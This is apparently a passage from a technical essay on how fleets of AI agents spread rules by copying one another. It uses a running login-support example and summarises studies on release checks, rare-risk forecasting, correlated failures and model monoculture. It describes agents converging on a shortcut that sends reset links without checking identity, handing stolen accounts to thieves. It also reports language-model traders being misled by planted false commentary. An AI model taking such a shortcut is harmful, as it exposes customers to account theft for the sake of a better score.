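In some problems, a fact is useful only in combination with others. A login from abroad may be suspicious if the customer is at home, and a login from home may be suspicious if the customer is abroad. An agent that knows only one of the two locations has no useful information, and a single vote among such agents does no better than chance under any reward. Wang and colleagues solve such problems by having agents vote in groups and then having the groups vote. They reward an agent only if its opinion was *pivotal*, meaning that removing it or adding a second copy would have changed its group's verdict. With about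 10,000 agents in 101 groups, accuracy reached 92 to 97 percent on four problems with two factors. On a harder problem with six factors, accuracy was 57 percent with the best two-layer voting arrangement, 87 percent with three layers and 90 percent with four.

This design needs both of its parts. Groups still perform at chance on these problems if they vote in two layers with ordinary feedback, or if they vote only once with rewards for pivotal opinions. The extra layers also slow learning, because an agent is rewarded only if it is pivotal at every layer.

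The scheme is demanding to run because the operator must eventually learn the true outcome, work out whose opinion was pivotal and average the payoffs over many rounds before agents copy one another. The agents must also answer a question jointly. A fleet of agents could use the scheme to vote on suspicious logins, but it doesn't apply to agents that each close their own tickets, because they have no shared verdict for it to correct.

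## How a deployed fleet differs from the copying models

In the copying models, nobody controls the fleet, but a company that runs AI agents can collect all their results, test a new rule before customers are exposed to it, and give it to every agent at once. Real fleets also depart from the models' assumptions that agents copy rules whole, draw their tasks independently from one shared mix, and start with every rule already in use somewhere. Some of these differences protect the careful rule, while others make a bad choice more damaging.

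### Choosing by average instead of by copying

An operator who has scored every ticket in the running example finds that the shortcut averages 4 and the careful rule 9. The operator therefore keeps the careful rule, even though the shortcut does better on the nine forgotten passwords and worse only on the one stolen account. But a rollout can change every agent overnight, whereas copying took 11 rounds to spread the shortcut through most of the fleet. The operator will probably choose wrongly less often than the copying agents do, though a wrong choice can reach every customer before the first complaint comes in.

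An average can also hide a trade-off that the company would reject. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a release process that compares the current agent with one proposed version, task by task, on the same development tasks. It counts how many failures the new version fixes and how many successes it breaks. On a tool-use benchmark, the process rejected a version with a better average because it fixed 42 tasks but broke 28, or 4 percent of those that had passed. Zhang also compared the process with and without this check on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

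| | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on held-out tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Development tasks broken | 18 | 95 |
| Share of successes broken | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Releases that broke too many tasks | 0 | 4 |

The check lowered success on held-out tasks by 0.8 percentage points and prevented most of the breakage. The reduction in breakage is expected, because the check rejects versions that break tasks and Zhang counted broken tasks only in the development set. The experiment supports checking task by task, but it doesn't show that the check protects tasks outside that set.

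Such a check works well for a login fleet that still uses the careful rule, because under pass-or-fail scoring, switching to the shortcut fixes nothing and breaks every stolen-account ticket. But the same check can keep a bad rule in place. Suppose the fleet already uses the shortcut, and one in ten customers who forgot a password would give up if an agent asked questions. In 100 tickets, switching to the careful rule would fix 10 stolen accounts and break 9 password resets. A process that rejects a version for breaking 4 percent of what used to work would also reject this switch. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes the general tension between weak validation, which lets shared skills drift, and strict validation, which slows useful updates.

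With results for each task type, the operator could see both sides of this trade and weight each failure by the harm it does. Ma and colleagues, whose system tests revised skills every night, report results by category. Over six simulated days with eight users, scores rose from 23 to 35 percent on search tasks, from 24 to 32 percent on safety tasks, and also in the two other categories reported. However, each category's scores are for the best version accepted in that category, so they would probably not reveal harm that a skill for one category did in another.

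Such reports also depend on how the operator sorts the tickets. If forgotten passwords and stolen accounts both count as "login problems", the report again combines them into a single average. Sorting also affects whether copying agents converge, but Urbano Arellano and Wang point out that the effect of merging task types is unpredictable, since merging can create a rule that beats all others or remove one.

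### What a test set leaves out

If one login ticket in 1,000 involves a stolen account, a random test of 500 tickets has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of including none. In that case, the shortcut scores 10 on every ticket, and the operator adopts it. A fleet of 1,000 agents that each handle ten login tickets a day would meet about ten stolen accounts on the first day.

The operator would need about 3,000 random tickets for a 95 percent chance of including at least one stolen account, and a single case may not be enough to show which rule is better. If the shortcut loses 5,000 on a stolen account, it averages about 5 per ticket, against 9 for the careful rule. But the shortcut's results vary so much that the operator would need more than 6,000 tickets before this gap was twice the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average.

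Testers can instead write 20 stolen-account tickets, score them separately and weight the result by how often such tickets occur. The shortcut's average is then 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000, again about 5, and finding it takes 20 extra tests instead of thousands. This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer for dangers that ordinary tests don't trigger. A model that usually answers a query safely may still answer it harmfully once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimated the probability p of a harmful answer to each test query and converted it into the score −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended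 it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries. With 900 test queries, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and it needs some variation in risk to extrapolate from. The login shortcut provides hardly any. It harms nobody on a forgotten-password ticket and nearly always harms the customer when an account has been stolen, so a test of 500 forgotten-password tickets would measure zero risk on every ticket.

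*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that tests on 30 percent of 7,725 queries reliably forecast results on the other 70 percent. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, split at random, so nearly every original had paraphrases in both groups. Forecasts like these can show an operator how badly a fleet will do on tasks similar to those already tested, but they are much less help with a type of task that no one has tested.

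### Combining rules and routing tickets

The models let agents copy only whole rules from a fixed list, but a company can write a new rule that combines two old ones. For example, agents could look for warning signs, such as a recent change of email address, and ask questions only when they find one. Suppose this routing rule catches a share d of stolen accounts and needlessly questions a share f of the customers who forgot a password. Its average payoff is

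4 + 5.9 × d − 0.9 × f.

The shortcut averages 4 points. Each stolen account that the rule catches saves 59 points, and each false alarm loses 1. If the rule catches 95 percent of stolen accounts and questions 10 percent of the other customers, it averages 9.5 and beats both older rules. Even with no false alarms, it must catch about 85 percent of stolen accounts to match the careful rule. It must also catch them before the agent sends the link, because recognizing a thief afterward doesn't return the account.

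Under imitate-if-better, the fleet might still reject the routing rule. If looking for the signs lowers the score by a tenth of a point, the rule scores at most 9.9 on a forgotten password, and the shortcut beats it on nine tickets out of ten. Even if looking doesn't lower the score, the shortcut wins once agents following the rule question more than about 11 percent of the customers who forgot a password, because false alarms then outnumber the thefts they catch. An operator who compares averages would choose the routing rule in the first case. In the second, the operator would choose it unless agents questioned more than two-thirds of those customers. Adding a better rule to the options therefore helps most when someone compares averages.

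Current systems already do some routing. In Ma and colleagues' system, each agent sees a catalogue of skills and loads those that seem relevant to its task. *SkillFocus* (2026) describes how to revise one capability of a shared skill at a time, so an update for password resets need not change how agents handle theft. But agents often misapply skills, even when a skill's limits are written into it. An operator should therefore measure how many stolen accounts the routing rule misses, for example by mixing invented theft tickets into ordinary work. The gains that Ma and colleagues report show that a catalogue can help with many kinds of task, but they don't show how often an agent fails to recognize a rare and dangerous one.

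### When rare tasks arrive together

Because the models draw each agent's task separately, a large fleet meets about the same number of stolen accounts in every round. Real attacks are less regular, since thieves may attack thousands of accounts in a day after a password leak. The table compares two fleets of 1,000 agents that all use the shortcut. Stolen accounts make up 10 percent of tickets in both over time, but in one fleet they fill one round in every ten.

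| | Tickets drawn separately | Stolen accounts arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a typical round | 81 to 119 | 0 |
| Failures in the worst of ten rounds | about 115 | 1,000 |
| Average payoff | 4 | 4 |
| Accounts lost per round if staff can rescue 150 | practically 0 | 85 on average |

The fleets have the same average payoff because the average counts each ticket's loss separately. They differ when the damage depends on how many failures happen at once, as when a small staff has to rescue the accounts.

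Rare tasks that arrive in bunches are also easier for a test to miss. If tickets about stolen accounts arrive on only one day in ten, a one-week trial misses them with probability 0.9^7, or 48 percent, even if it covers 70,000 tickets. A trial has to cover many separate days or include a simulated wave of thefts.

Bunching can help the careful rule if a round of stolen-account tickets comes early. Suppose ten agents in a fleet of 1,000 start with the shortcut, and each agent looks at one peer per round. If each agent draws its ticket separately, the shortcut almost always takes over. If all agents draw the same type of ticket in each round, stolen accounts have a 19 percent chance of coming up in the first two rounds. When they do, fewer than one shortcut user remains on average. But if ten rounds of forgotten passwords come first, probably no careful agents are left to copy when the stolen-account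 tickets arrive.

Agents can also fail together because they respond alike to the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this with language models that traded in a simulated financial market. If each of N agents has errors with variance v, and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the group's average error is

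ρ × v + (1 − ρ) × v / N.

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but leaves ρ × v unchanged. In a fleet of 1,000 agents handling login tickets, a correlation of 0.1 between agents' failures would make the share of failed tickets fluctuate about ten times as much as it would if the failures were independent.

Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. They estimate that averaging such models, however many, would reduce the variance from 0.021 to no less than 0.010. The evidence on capability is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs all came from the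 same seven models.

In the market simulations, the price at first stayed closer to the asset's true value as more language-model traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only language-model traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was neutral. The false commentary also told traders to act on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may come from their following that instruction.

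These traders did not copy one another. In a fleet that does copy, a shared rule would add to whatever similarity the agents already have. An operator should therefore test the whole fleet against one misleading message or a burst of thefts, as well as testing single agents. The market experiment supports running such a test but doesn't show which remedy would work.

### Siblings with the same ideas

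In the copying models, every rule is in use at the start. Deployed agents that run on the same language model may all begin with nearly the same rule, leaving few different rules to copy. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike language models are by asking 16 of them, and 301 people, to name things such as a city or a color. Some participants could earn a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

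| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

With no such reward, 50 people gave an average of about 32 different answers per question. Fifty copies of one model gave between 1 and 12, depending on the model.

This lack of variety protects the careful rule if every agent starts with it, at least until one finds the shortcut, but if they all start with the shortcut, there is no careful agent to copy. An operator can create some variety by asking for it. Copies agreed less than half as often when they had a reason to differ, and less still when they first listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also made copies agree less, but they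 still agreed more often than people did.

Using several models also helps, since different models agreed less than copies of one model did in all three conditions. Ross and colleagues found that a shared provider made no clear difference, but they compared only pairs of different models, so their result does not cover copies of one model. Replacing some copies with a different model should add variety, though choosing that model from another company may not add much more. How much this would protect login customers is uncertain, because two agents can name different colors and still fail on the same stolen account.

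### Going back to an earlier version

In the models, a rule is lost permanently once no agent uses it, but a company can store a rule that its agents have stopped using. Ma and colleagues' system keeps records even of the skill revisions it rejects, and Zhang saves every proposed change with a list of the tasks it fixed or broke. A fleet with no careful agents can therefore return to the careful rule if someone has kept it and has a reason to restore it.

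How easily the fleet can return to its earlier behavior depends on what changed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can reverse edits to prompts and memories, but cannot precisely roll back changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A company that saved the old weights can load them again, but it loses everything the model has learned since, good and bad.

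An old prompt may also produce different behavior with new tools. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that a release record can cover tools, permissions and approval policies as well as prompts. It also mentions Cerebrum, which distributes agents in versioned packages but has no formal process for vetting uploaded agents. An operator can use a version history to restore an earlier version, but the history doesn't show whether that version was safe. If the company keeps its old logs, agents that learn from them may write a deleted skill again.

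Restoring a rule does not undo the harm done while it was missing. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents adopts the shortcut, one login ticket in 1,000 concerns a stolen account, and complaints take three weeks to arrive. The fleet will have handed about 210 accounts to thieves before the first complaint arrives. Had the company tried the shortcut on only 5 percent of its tickets, the number would be about 10. This is a good reason to introduce new rules in stages and to wait at each stage for as long as complaints usually take to arrive. The argument rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Both Zhang and Ma and colleagues tested their systems on benchmarks that score each run at once, so their results don't show how well a company would recover from losses that surface weeks later.

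### Customers who need different rules

One fleet may serve both a discussion forum, where hardly anyone steals accounts, and a bank, where thieves try constantly. Ertner (2022), in *Social learning under heterogeneous preferences*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, extends Schlag's model to two groups that may do best with different options. Each agent observes a random member of the whole population without knowing that member's group. Ertner proved that under any copying rule, at least one group's average payoff can fall. For example, if each group already uses its own best option and the two options differ, an agent that copies at all will sometimes copy a member of the other group and end up worse off. If both groups do best with the same option, the most effective of Schlag's copying rules lead both groups to it.

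Suppose the forum and the bank each have half the agents, and stolen accounts still make up 10 percent of the fleet's login tickets. Suppose also that agents use the procedure from Schlag that depends only on how far their own result fell short, not on the peer's score. Ertner's formula for the balance point then gives the shares in the last row.

| | Forum | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts among login tickets | 0.5% | 19.5% |
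| Average payoff of the shortcut | 9.7 | −1.7 |
| Average payoff of the careful rule | 9 | 9 |
| Agents that end up with the shortcut | 62% | 4% |

Neither group settles fully on the rule that works better for it. The fleet averages 9.0, no more than if every agent used the careful rule. If agents copied only within their own group, the forum agents would settle on the shortcut and the bank agents on the careful rule, and the fleet would average 9.35.

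Group sizes also matter, because the shortcut would take over at the bank too if the forum had 95 percent of the agents. An operator who looked only at the fleet-wide average would also wrongly choose the shortcut for the bank, because it would average 9.1 and the careful rule 9. The operator should therefore compare rules separately for each customer and let agents copy only from siblings with a similar mix of tasks. Comparing by customer also reduces good-state bias, which favors whichever rule has the easier tickets. Ertner's results support these precautions in theory, but Ertner derived the balance point for only one way of copying and used simulations to support the claim that the groups reach it.

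The mix of tasks can also change over time. A wave of thefts can, within a day, push stolen accounts above one in 60 login tickets, the point beyond which the shortcut is the worse rule. An operator with a score for each task type can recalculate the averages without new tests, but needs to know the current frequencies. Agents that use the shortcut can't supply those frequencies because they never ask who the customer is.

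Keeping 5 percent of the agents on the careful rule would solve this. In a fleet of 1,000, they would question about 500 customers a day and find about eight stolen accounts on a day when one in 60 tickets involved one. If only 1 percent of tickets involved stolen accounts, the shortcut would score 0.4 points more per ticket than the careful rule, so keeping these agents careful would lower the fleet's average score by 0.02 points per ticket.
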